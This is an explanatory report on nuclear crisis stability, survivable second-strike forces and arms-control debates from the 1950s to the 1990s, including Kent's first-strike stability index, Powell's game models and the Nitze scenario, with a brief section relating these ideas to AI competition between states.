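# Crisis stability, second-strike forces and arms control: what the nuclear debates of the 1980s and 1990s say about AI

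## The concepts and the history behind them

Crisis stability is a concept from nuclear strategy. A crisis between two nuclear-armed states is stable if neither would gain enough from striking first to do so, and neither expects the other to strike first. American analysts developed the idea in the 1950s. It came up repeatedly in the debates of the 1980s and 1990s over which missiles the superpowers should build and which they should give up. Scholars now use it to assess how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect relations between nuclear rivals.

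The idea builds on deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to act by making the action look too dangerous or too unlikely to succeed. Between nuclear powers, the danger is retaliation. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after suffering such an attack. Counterforce means aiming at the rival's weapons and command posts instead of its cities.

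Strategists have disagreed about targets for as long as nuclear weapons have existed. Michael Gerson's history of strategic stability, in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), goes back to two books of 1946. In *The Absolute Weapon*, Bernard Brodie treated the atomic bomb as a threat to cities and trusted in the ability to retaliate. In *There Will Be No Time*, William Borden predicted a war between air bases, in which each side would attack the other's bombers first and leave the cities for later. Strategists took another decade to connect the danger Borden had identified, an attack on the forces themselves, with Brodie's remedy, the ability to retaliate.

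### Wohlstetter and the force that invites attack

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that a state deters attack with the weapons it would have left after its rival's most effective attack. He thought people were wrong to count the peacetime total, because the number left may be far smaller. Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He disagreed with most Western commentators, who by the late 1950s thought that deterrence was automatic because both sides had hydrogen bombs and so neither would dare to attack.

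One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to hold off ten thousand Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, the chance of one surviving the attack directed at it would be around one in a million. Buying more bombers would not solve the problem either. A squadron with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a single missile costing about $16 million might destroy it on an unprotected airfield. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

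Wohlstetter listed six requirements for a retaliatory force, and surviving an attack was only one of them. The force must also be affordable and safe from accidents in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. A weapon that does well on one requirement can do badly on another. Submarines, for example, are hard to reach with an order for much the same reasons that they are hard to find.

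Near the end of the paper, Wohlstetter describes a case in which each side could wipe out the other's forces by shooting first. The two would be like gunfighters in a Western, for whom waiting is the riskier choice. If an attacker can destroy a force on the ground, both sides are tempted to strike first, the rival because it might disarm the owner in one blow and the owner because it may lose the weapons if it waits. Wohlstetter's example was the American Thor and Jupiter missiles then bound for Europe. They would be too close to the Soviet Union to survive an attack but well placed to deliver one, so Soviet planners could reasonably take them for first-strike weapons.

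Wohlstetter did not develop these ideas alone. Brodie had used the gunfight analogy in 1954, according to the history in Colby and Gerson, and Wohlstetter and a colleague had made a similar point in an internal RAND paper that year. Few people read either work, but the version that *Foreign Affairs* printed in January 1959 was widely read in the field.

### Schelling and the reciprocal fear of surprise attack

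Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked with RAND, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether fear alone could drive two sides into a war that neither wanted. The paper opens with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960.

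Schelling modelled this as a game. In its simplest form, each side scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both attack at once, *h* for a successful surprise attack and −*h* for suffering one. Let *P* be the probability that the rival will attack regardless, out of madness or by mistake. Waiting scores (1 − *P*) − *hP* on average, and attacking scores *h*(1 − *P*). Attacking is therefore better when *P* exceeds 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, attacking is better when the rival is more likely than not to attack.

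Two players who calculate perfectly and know the odds do not fall into a spiral, which surprised people who expected one. If *P* is below the threshold for both, their fears about each other's fears add nothing and neither attacks. If it is above the threshold for either, both attack at once. To get a spiral, Schelling had to introduce something less than perfect calculation. Nerves are enough, and so is a fallible warning system, which can mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real one. A frightened government will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake, and that gives its rival a reason to lower its own standard of evidence too.

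Survivable weapons reduce *h*. If the victim's forces can survive a surprise attack and hit back, the attacker gains little, and striking first is worthwhile only if war is nearly certain. Schelling drew the counterintuitive conclusion that a weapon that can only kill people gives its owner no reason to strike first, while one accurate enough to destroy missiles does. Agreements against surprise attack should therefore protect the weapons. By the same reasoning, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

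In all this, American analysts assumed that Soviet leaders would reason about vulnerability the same way the analysts did. This was a large assumption, and they had almost no evidence for it, according to the history in Colby and Gerson. Schelling also cared about more than stability. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that in the same years Schelling was working on how to use nuclear weapons to coerce an adversary, and sent President Kennedy a paper on nuclear strategy during the Berlin crisis.

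### Terms that are easy to confuse

Crisis stability concerns what happens within days or hours, while arms-race stability concerns what happens over years. Arms-race stability is the condition in which neither side has a strong reason to build more or different weapons in response to the other. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traces both kinds of instability to a government's fear that its forces would not survive an attack. They differ in how long the government has to respond. An example of crisis instability that stopped well short of nuclear use came in October 1969, at the height of a border crisis with the Soviet Union, when China's defence minister, Lin Biao, feared an imminent nuclear attack and put the country's nuclear forces on alert. The Soviet build-up of the 1960s is an example of arms-race instability. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content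 with a small long-range force until early 1962. He then learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. This seems to have been part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba and authorised a large build-up of long-range forces that year.

Preemption, which is striking because an attack seems imminent, also differs from prevention. Acton writes that Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on preemption, in part because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to do the same. Prevention is striking because the rival will be stronger later, even if no attack is in sight. The mathematician John von Neumann advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union, according to The India Forum (2025). Crisis stability is about preemption. Survivable forces can help against prevention as well, but a government that expects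 to be overtaken has a motive to strike that does not depend on fear of an imminent attack.

"Strategic stability" is the loosest of these terms. Acton reports that Edward Warner, a US arms negotiator, distinguished three senses. In the narrowest, it means that states have no incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. More broadly, it means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and most broadly, a world in which states get along. American officials mostly use the narrow sense. According to PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), that sense closely follows a joint US-Soviet statement. Russian officials use the term more broadly. This report uses the narrow sense, which covers both crisis stability and arms-race stability, unless a source defines the term otherwise.

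Many writers, including Pollack (2017), use "first-strike stability" as another name for crisis stability. Acton reserves the term for the part of crisis stability that depends on hardware, such as the accuracy of missiles and the strength of silos. Panic, bad advice and misread signals can make a crisis unstable even when both states' hardware favors stability. These factors are also much harder to include in the mathematical models that analysts later built.

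### How each type of force survives

Bombers are the easiest to destroy, because they spend most of their time parked. By Wohlstetter's figures, American bombers in the mid-1950s flew an average of 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time. They survive by spreading out over many airfields and taking off on warning. Their great advantage is that they can turn back. Under the "fail-safe" procedure of the time, crews who took off on an alarm returned to base unless they received a specific order to go on.

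A missile silo is an underground concrete shaft. Its strength and its distance from other silos protect the missile inside, because an attacker has to land a warhead close to each silo. A miss of two or three miles hardly matters in an attack on a large city, as Schelling observed, but it can save a silo. Silos are at known locations, however, so they become more vulnerable as the rival's warheads become more accurate. The owner can compensate with launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. But this leaves only minutes to decide, the warning may be false, and a missile cannot be recalled after launch. A central dispute of the late 1970s and early 1980s was how vulnerable American silos had become.

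Mobile missiles, on trucks or trains, survive because the attacker does not know where they are. They have usually been less accurate than missiles in silos and carried smaller payloads. They are most likely to survive if they leave their garrisons in a crisis, but Acton warns that dispersal can look like preparation for war and that it raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

Submarines are the best-concealed nuclear forces. In the 1950s Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of the US Navy, argued for its Polaris submarines by saying that forces safe from surprise would "gain time to think in periods of tension". Submarines, like other mobile forces, have long been hard to communicate with. A survivable weapon is of little use without nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures by which leaders detect an attack and order or withhold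 nuclear use. By the time Acton wrote, every state with nuclear weapons had mobile missiles, missile submarines or both.

In 1970 the United States fielded the first MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), a missile carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target. Schelling's earlier arithmetic, from the days of one warhead per missile, helps explain why it mattered. If each shot has an even chance of destroying its target, and a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, an attacker facing 200 missiles must fire just over 200 to get the survivors below 100. Against 400 missiles it must fire more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. Large forces on both sides were therefore safer than small ones.

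With ten warheads on each missile, those 2,400 shots take only 240 missiles. A MIRVed missile in a silo is also a much better target. An attacker who uses two warheads to destroy a silo has a net loss of one warhead if the missile inside carries one, but a net gain of eight if it carries ten. The missile is therefore both useful for a first strike and a tempting target for one. In 2010 the US government still gave this as its reason for returning its land-based missiles to single warheads.

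### From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s

These are the events that later arguments keep coming back to.

- **Late 1970s:** the Soviet Union fields large MIRVed missiles, chiefly the SS-18 and SS-19.
- **1979:** the superpowers sign the SALT II treaty; Soviet troops enter Afghanistan; NATO decides to base new American missiles in Europe.
- **1983:** President Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme; a Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner; a Soviet warning system reports an American attack that is not happening; NATO holds the exercise Able Archer 83.
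- **1987:** the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.
- **1990:** the US-Soviet joint statement on strategic stability.
- **1991:** the START I treaty in July, a failed coup in Moscow in August, and the end of the Soviet Union in December.
- **1993:** the START II treaty between the United States and Russia.
- **1994:** Ukraine agrees to give up the Soviet warheads left on its territory.

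### Two ways of applying the ideas to AI

Most of the recent literature treats AI as a possible threat to nuclear deterrence. In *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe how large numbers of sensors, AI that sifts their data, and accurate conventional missiles could together put mobile launchers at risk, and perhaps submarines. They add that cyberattacks might cut leaders off from their forces, and that AI advising those leaders could shorten the time they have to decide or give them wrong advice. They acknowledge that the same technology could also help the side hiding its forces, for instance by feeding false data to the rival's sensors, but most of their contributors are pessimistic about the near future.

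Other writers start from the AI projects themselves. If one state could gain a decisive advantage by building a dominant AI system first, its rivals would want to stop it, perhaps with threats. Under the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other whoever strikes first. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but a state following MAIM would have to act before its rival's project succeeds, because the rival will be stronger later. Strategists in the 1950s called acting early for this reason prevention.

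## The view that survivable forces keep a crisis stable

At the end of the 1980s, Glenn Kent, Randall DeValk and David Thaler of RAND tried to measure how tempting a first strike would be to either superpower in a crisis. Kent, a retired Air Force general who had joined a Harvard arms control seminar in the early 1960s with Schelling's help, wanted to turn Schelling's reasoning about fear into a calculation about actual weapons. They argued that a leader compares the likely outcome of striking first with that of waiting and perhaps being struck first. If the weapons on both sides can survive an attack, the two outcomes are nearly equally bad, and neither side has much reason to go first.

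*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) treats first-strike stability as a more demanding test than deterrence. Kent explained the difference in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008. American planners usually tested deterrence by asking whether starting a nuclear war would be worse for Soviet leaders than the status quo. American forces passed that test easily, because the status quo did no damage and even a modest number of surviving American weapons could do terrible damage. In a deep crisis, though, Soviet leaders might doubt that the status quo would last. Kent therefore set the cost of waiting at the cost of going second multiplied by the probability of having to. American leaders would make the same comparison.

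Kent used "first-strike stability" to mean only the part of crisis stability that depends on the weapons, because he saw no way to quantify the human part. He wanted to make sure that the weapons, at least, would not push anyone into war.

### How the index works

The calculation starts with one side attacking the other's weapons. The attacker hits the most worthwhile targets first: submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in silos. The least worthwhile targets are bombers already in the air and submarines on patrol, and an attacker may do better to save its warheads than to search for those. Each stage uses up some of the attacker's weapons and destroys some of the victim's. Each side can then fire its remaining weapons at what Kent called "value". On the Soviet side this meant the population, war industry, the leadership and the forces that could invade other countries.

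The next step is to convert weapons into damage. Each additional weapon adds less damage, because the attacker hits the most valuable targets first. RAND estimated that 2,000 weapons could damage 80 per cent of American target value but only about 55 per cent of Soviet target value, which was less concentrated.

Kent and Thaler added the index itself in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They defined the cost of a nuclear war to one side as:

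Cost = damage to self + *L* × (1 − damage to the rival)

Damage runs from 0 to 1. The weight *L* expresses how much a leader minds leaving the rival unharmed. Kent set it at 0.3, on the assumption that leaders care more about limiting damage to their own country than about inflicting it. If both sides lose 70 per cent of their value, the cost to each is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.79. The lowest possible cost under this formula is zero, for a country that destroys its rival completely and suffers no damage.

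For each side, the analyst divides its losses if it strikes first by its losses if it strikes second. Multiplying the two ratios gives the index, which runs from 0 to 1. An index of 1 means that neither side can reduce its losses by striking first, and 0 means that at least one side can strike first without any losses.

In a hypothetical case with two identical rivals, a first strike destroys much of the other side's retaliatory force if the forces are vulnerable, but nearly all of it survives if they are not.

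| Forces | Order | Damage to self | Damage to rival | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Going first | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Vulnerable | Going second | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Survivable | Going first | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Survivable | Going second | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Each side's ratio is about 0.62 with vulnerable forces and about 0.97 with survivable ones, while the index rises from about 0.38 to about 0.95.

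Each ratio is also a threshold for striking first. Suppose that peace brings no loss and that a leader believes the rival will attack with probability *p*. Striking first brings a certain loss of *C*₁, while waiting brings an average loss of *p* × *C*₂, so striking looks less bad once *p* is greater than *C*₁/*C*₂. That threshold is 62 per cent for a leader with vulnerable forces and 97 per cent for one with survivable forces. It is the same kind of threshold as Schelling's 1 − *h*, but calculated from the forces themselves.

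The assumption that a peaceful ending brings no loss is optimistic, because a crisis may end with one side giving up something important. If a peaceful ending brings a loss of 0.2 on the same scale, the threshold for the vulnerable force falls from 0.62 to 0.52, while the threshold for the survivable force falls only from 0.97 to 0.96. Survivable weapons therefore help most when a leader is unhappy with how the crisis is going, which is when they are needed.

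The index's absolute values mean little, because they depend on *L*. The vulnerable forces have an index of 0.44 if *L* is 0 and 0.29 if *L* is 1. The survivable forces score much higher in both cases, at 0.96 and 0.92. Kent used the index for comparisons of this sort and did not claim to know what level was safe. The index can also be the same for equal and lopsided pairs. It is 0.38 when both sides have ratios of 0.62, and also when one side's ratio is 0.38 and the other's is 1. In the second pair, the leader with a ratio of 1 has nothing to gain from going first, while the other would strike on a 38 per cent chance of attack.

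### Why warheads per missile matter

Kent had seen at the Harvard seminar that an agreement could unintentionally make forces less survivable. Two professors proposed that each side confine its mobile missiles to an area of 50 by 50 kilometres. Kent assumed that one attacking missile would destroy everything within an area of 3.5 square kilometres and that each side wanted 300 missiles to survive. If the rival fires *n* missiles into the area, the fraction surviving is *e* to the power −3.5*n*/2,500. Against 400 attacking missiles, 57 per cent survive, so the defender needs 525. The rival then needs more than 525 for its own security, and the buildup continues without end. When the two forces are equal, no more than about 263 missiles on each side can survive, however many each side builds.

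Enlarging the area to 3,000 square kilometres allowed both sides to have their 300 surviving missiles, provided that each deployed between roughly 600 and 1,200. A small area would have made the agreement easier to verify, but Kent concluded that neither side could then have felt secure. Better intelligence about where the missiles are has the same effect as a smaller area.

For missiles in silos, the key factor is how much destructive power each silo contains. Kent compared a force of 100 large missiles with one of 800 small missiles that had the same total power. An attacker would have to spread its weapons over eight times as many silos to destroy the small missiles. He wanted treaties to limit the total size of the missiles, but the negotiators of the 1970s limited their number, partly because silos are easy to count. A Soviet SS-18 with ten warheads therefore counted the same as a much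 smaller American missile.

MIRVs made the problem worse, since two warheads aimed at a silo could now destroy a missile carrying ten. In illustrative figures that Kent used, a Soviet warhead had a 70 per cent chance of destroying an American silo, so two independent shots would destroy it 91 per cent of the time. An attacker with single-warhead missiles must use two of them to attack one silo this way, while one ten-warhead missile can attack five.

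If each side has 1,000 warheads, striking first can be an enormous advantage or close to suicidal, depending on how many missiles carry them. If each side has 100 missiles, an attacker can aim two warheads at every silo using only 20 missiles, and still have 800 warheads for cities or a second round. If each side has 1,000 missiles, an attacker that fires all of them at the same rate covers only half of the silos, which leaves it disarmed and the victim with 500 missiles.

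Kent therefore thought that putting the new ten-warhead American MX missile in silos, as the Scowcroft Commission recommended in 1983, reduced first-strike stability. The START II treaty of 1993 was meant to eliminate land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

### What RAND found about alerts and cuts

When Kent and colleagues applied their calculations to the forces of the late 1980s, they found no undue degree of first-strike instability. Even on an ordinary day, enough of each side's weapons would have survived an attack that neither superpower could greatly limit the damage to itself by striking first. The surviving weapons would have been chiefly those on submarines at sea and, for the United States, on bombers ready to take off.

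They also found that putting forces on alert improves first-strike stability, contrary to the common belief that it makes war more likely. A submarine at sea or a mobile missile outside its garrison is harder to destroy, so waiting is less risky for its owner and a first strike is less attractive to the rival. Kent recommended that leaders learn to see an early alert as stabilising. He still preferred forces that are survivable day to day, because leaders then don't have to decide during a crisis whether to put them on alert.

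The formula was almost bound to give this result because it has no term for what the rival thinks an alert means. An alert raises the probability of attack at which the rival's leader would strike. But it can also look like preparation for war, as Acton warned, so it may raise the leader's estimate of that probability too. Kent's finding holds for the weapons, but it holds for the crisis as a whole only if the first effect is larger.

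Reducing the number of weapons alone does little for stability and can weaken it, because the types of weapon and how they are based matter more than the total. In his RAND memoir, Kent gives the example of cutting the submarine fleet without keeping a larger share of it at sea. A ban on mobile land-based missiles would do similar harm. Kent and his colleagues wanted negotiators to combine any cuts with better protection for the remaining weapons.

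They found that some cheating would improve first-strike stability, a result so awkward that they decided not to emphasise it. If each side knew that the other had illegal missiles but could not find them, those missiles would be safe from attack. By the same logic, a larger arsenal need not be dangerous, so long as both sides also have plenty of weapons that the other cannot target. Kent admitted that an arms race would damage relations in other ways. The index describes one moment in a crisis, and a government cannot use it to predict what its rival will build over the next ten years.

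Kent recalls that around 1985 a US government working group criticised one of his proposals because it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviet Union to make its forces less vulnerable. He protested until the group removed the criticism. But he accepted that his aim was in tension with extended deterrence, the US promise to defend its allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. That promise relied on Soviet leaders fearing that a war in Europe would get out of control.

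Wagner (1991) later modelled that use of counterforce weapons in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*. In Wagner's games, a state needs its rival to believe there is some chance, however small, that it would attack as a last resort, but it does not need to be confident of winning a nuclear war. A government that relies on its rival's belief has a reason to stop short of perfect first-strike stability.

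### What missile defences would do

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative raised the question of whether missile defences would make a crisis safer. Kent and DeValk showed how such defences could make one more dangerous. They assumed that each superpower had roughly realistic forces, excluding bombers, and could intercept 3,800 warheads.

Suppose the Soviet Union strikes first with 5,000 accurate warheads. The American defences stop 3,800, and the other 1,200 destroy enough silos to leave the United States with 800 land-based warheads and 3,000 on submarines. The United States fires all 3,800 in reply, and the Soviet defences stop them all. Now suppose the United States strikes first. It has only 1,500 warheads suited to attacking silos, and none gets through. The Soviet Union replies with 7,000 warheads, and 3,200 reach the United States. The Soviet Union can therefore escape missile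 damage only if it strikes first. Kent called this "conditional survival".

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, extended the index to cover such cases. They concluded that first-strike stability would generally suffer if either superpower built nationwide defences to compete with the other's missiles. Stability was lowest in a middle range that Kent named the "sinkhole", where American defences could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and Soviet defences about 2,000 to 5,000. Defences of that size are too weak to stop a full attack but may be able to stop what remains of the rival's force after a first strike.

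Very strong defences on both sides would raise the index again, since neither country would suffer much whoever struck first. Strong defences on only one side would also give a high index, because the undefended country would face disaster whether it struck first or second and so would have little incentive to hurry. A high index therefore means that the order of attack makes little difference, not that both countries are safe.

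Kent and Thaler thought that a small defence against accidental launches or attacks by third countries might do no harm. The first phase of the planned American system seemed larger than that. A safe transition to strong defences would require effective bombers on both sides, because bombers could still retaliate when missiles could not get through. Kent once explained all this to a senior official in the missile-defence programme, ending with a chart of the index. The official pointed to the lowest part of the chart and said that this was where they wanted to be.

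### Powell's reply

In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Robert Powell (1989) showed that some crises are completely stable even when there is an advantage in striking first. If war seems likely enough, a leader may see striking first as the least bad option, even though retaliation would be terrible. But a leader who strikes out of fear must have a reason to expect an attack, and two rational rivals may never give each other such a reason.

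A simple game shows how this can happen. The two rivals with vulnerable forces, whose index was 0.38, take turns. On each turn, a government can strike and lose 0.63, back down and lose 0.2, or hold on and pass the turn to its rival. Both know which turn is the last, and neither can hold on then. Weapons never go off by accident. The government with the last turn will back down, because it loses less that way than by striking. Its rival knows this and has no attack to fear on the turn before, so it does not strike either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the probability of war is zero.

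Small changes to the rules can undo this. If both governments must decide at the same moment, each may strike because it expects the other to, like Schelling's householder and burglar. The same can happen if backing down does not protect a government from attack, since the last turn is then no longer safe. Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Crisis stability games*, solved two models of escalation and found that the solution could switch from waiting to preempting, depending on the structure of the game and the values given to the outcomes. Powell's proof covers a class of games to which a real crisis may not belong, but it does show that a low index is not enough to start a war, and that something else has to make a leader believe an attack is coming.

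Powell's later work located the danger in the risks that governments run on purpose. If both sides have secure second-strike forces, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately. But either can raise the risk that events will get out of control, and wait for the other to give in. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) defined a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. If a state would lose nothing by prevailing, and a tenth as much by backing down as it would in a nuclear strike, its resolve is 10 per cent.

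When both states know which is more resolute, the less resolute one gives way at the start and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each thinks it may be the more resolute. Survivable forces do not prevent this contest of resolve, and Schelling first described it between states that had them. These forces remove the reward for a deliberate first strike, but a clash between local commanders or an error in warning could still make the states lose control.

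This also gives a second argument against missile defences. Kent worried that a defended country could gain by striking first. Powell concluded that an American defence, unless it was extremely effective, would probably make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely, because the country would feel safer, push harder in a crisis and so accept more risk.

### More than two nuclear powers

Kent and Powell both began with two superpowers. In *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (1995), Melvin Best and Jerome Bracken extended RAND's approach to several. The comparison becomes harder for each government because weapons it uses against one rival can no longer deter the others, and a country that stays out of the war may emerge the strongest. These are reasons for restraint, but each additional nuclear power is also one more country that might attack first.

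Powell's *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of his 1990 book, gives a rule for the second problem. Suppose each of *M* nuclear powers would strike only if it thought the probability of war was above some threshold. The crisis is completely stable if that threshold is higher than (*M* − 1)/*M*, which is one half for two powers, two thirds for three, and eight ninths for nine.

If every power had the same threshold as in the worked example, vulnerable forces, with a threshold of 0.62, would pass the test with two powers but fail it with three. Survivable forces, with a threshold of 0.97, would still pass with nine. Failing the test does not mean that war will follow, because Powell's condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The example's thresholds also come from a war between two countries, so they would change if others could join in. Still, the more nuclear powers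 there are, the more survivable their weapons need to be to give the same guarantee.

### Leaders who do not calculate

Paul Davis, who also worked at RAND, argued in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989) that analysts gave too much weight to calculations about weapons and too little to the people who would have to decide. Kent was one of the report's reviewers. Davis began by writing short stories that ended in a nuclear first strike, drawing on history, fiction, war games and conversations with people who planned nuclear operations. He then compared the reasoning in the stories with what psychologists knew about common errors of judgment.

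Most of the imagined leaders acted from desperation or fatalism. Such a leader, Davis wrote, "feels compulsions more than he sees incentives". These leaders had come to believe that total war was inevitable, that the enemy would almost certainly go first, or that going second would be much worse than going first. Davis called these "dangerous ideas" and thought that people under stress could adopt them even when they were false, because people tend to ignore unlikely outcomes, play down the drawbacks of the option they favour and see an opponent as purely malevolent. A desperate leader may look only at the best or the worst case of an attack, rather than the expected result that an analyst uses in peacetime. Davis cited Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor as an example of such reasoning.

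He did not think that most leaders would behave this way. Politicians are seldom overawed by technical military calculations, usually ask several people for advice, and place an enormous value on avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. But leaders might change under the strain of a nuclear crisis, or might hand some decisions to commanders who saw their job as completing a mission. Davis proposed computer models of different patterns of reasoning, but conceded that nobody could test them against real nuclear decisions. Nobody can test Kent's index that way either, although one can at least count the missiles and silos that go into it.

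In the worked example, a fatalistic leader puts the probability of attack at 100 per cent, which is above any threshold, including the 97 per cent for survivable forces. Survivable weapons still reduce what such a leader gains by striking first. Striking first reduces the loss from 1.02 to 0.63 with vulnerable forces, but only from 0.94 to 0.91 with survivable ones. A leader who strikes first with survivable forces and was wrong about the attack has lost 0.91 needlessly.

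Davis wanted leaders to understand this before a crisis began. He supported more survivable forces and communications. He also wanted both superpowers to rethink war plans that depended on destroying weapons or leaders quickly, because such plans are easier to carry out in a first strike. He recommended war games for senior officials, and checklists and displays that could counter dangerous ideas as they arose. Above all, he thought military plans should constantly remind leaders that their country could not escape catastrophe even by striking first.

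## The view that a rival's lead opens a window of vulnerability

Paul Nitze, who had held senior national security posts since the 1940s and helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow, warned from the mid-1970s that the Soviet Union was about to gain an advantage in land-based missiles that would let it get its way in a crisis. He did not believe that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as a catastrophe that neither side could escape. By the end of the 1970s Americans were talking about a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one side's forces are open to a disarming attack. The window would open in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union had enough accurate MIRVed missiles to destroy the American silos, and close later in the decade, when new American missiles arrived.

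### Surrender or suicide

Officials in the Carter administration called the danger the Nitze scenario. In this scenario, the Soviet Union destroys most of the American missiles in silos but spares the cities. The president still has submarines at sea, but their missiles are not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, so they are useful mainly against cities. If the president fires them, the Soviet Union destroys American cities with the missiles it held back. The alternative is to surrender, which would save 100 million American lives in the version told in *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

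In December 1978 Nitze told an audience in Chicago that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy 90 per cent of American land-based missiles with a third of its own MIRVed ones. In a letter to Senator Frank Church the next year, he estimated that a Soviet first strike would also destroy 35 per cent of American submarine missiles and half of the bombers. By his estimate, the Soviet Union would use about 35 per cent of its land-based warheads, less than 20 per cent of its submarine missiles and no bombers.

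Nitze worried most about how much the attacker would have left. In *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism* (1974), he worked through an example using throw-weight, the useful weight a missile can send towards its target. He assumed that destroying 1,200 silos and other fixed targets would take 2.4 million pounds, blanketing the airspace into which American bombers would escape would take another 3 million, and attacking 100 patches of sea where submarines might be would take 1.5 million, for a total of about 7 million pounds. Nitze expected the Soviet Union to have at least 10 million and perhaps 15 million or more, and concluded that it could keep about half in reserve. This is right for 15 million pounds, but at 10 million the reserve is closer to 30 per cent. He warned readers that his assumptions were only illustrative.

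Nitze did not expect the Soviet Union to launch this attack. He wrote in the same essay that Soviet leaders did not want a nuclear war and would not want one even with overwhelming superiority. Following the military theorist Clausewitz, he thought an aggressor would always rather get what it wants without fighting. He feared that Soviet leaders would take more risks in places like the Middle East, because they knew that an American president who looked ahead to the end of the scenario would back down. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had been ahead and the Soviet Union had given way, but in the next crisis the positions might be reversed. Other countries would notice, and would either accommodate Moscow or build their own nuclear weapons.

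Schelling and Kent had studied the danger that leaders would strike because they were afraid of being struck. Nitze described a different danger, in which a confident Soviet leader expects to win without striking at all.

Many people doubted that a lead in missiles could be worth so much. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" According to the National Institute for Public Policy, he had changed his mind by 1979 and held that American superiority had been valuable and that the coming Soviet superiority was worrying.

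Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, did not change his view. He and Nitze argued in August 1977 about whether a war that killed 100 million Soviet citizens and 70 million Americans was really different from one with the numbers reversed. Nitze thought a president would act differently in the two cases. Brown answered that it was hard to tell one catastrophe on that scale from another, and that the estimates were far too uncertain to support the distinction.

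Estimates of the damage from American retaliation were uncertain. In 1976 Nitze told Carter and his advisers that by the mid-1980s it might kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. Brown and others objected that this relied on questionable assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. A 1980 US intelligence estimate judged that the surviving American forces could destroy more than 70 per cent of Soviet "economic value". Nitze's figure measures deaths and the later one measures economic damage, and evacuating cities saves people but not factories. Still, a Soviet leader would have had to be very sure of Nitze's figure to ignore the intelligence estimate.

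In 1978 McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, called Nitze's scenarios "highly implausible" but the vulnerability of the silos "unpleasantly real".

In Powell's later models, a government accepts more risk if it expects to lose less in a nuclear war. Destroying the silos would not much reduce what the Soviet Union stood to lose, because thousands of warheads would remain on American submarines. The advantage in missiles would therefore be worth something only if Soviet leaders were confident that the president would not fire those warheads. The disagreement is over whether they were. Nitze thought so, based on the size of the Soviet missile programme, Soviet plans to shelter civilians, and Soviet conduct abroad. He thought the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 supported this view.

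### How many silos survive

The claim about the silos themselves is easier to check. It depends mainly on accuracy, which analysts measure by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half of the warheads land. The other quantity is the lethal radius, the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo. The chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo is then:

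*P* = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance is one half, as the definition of CEP requires.

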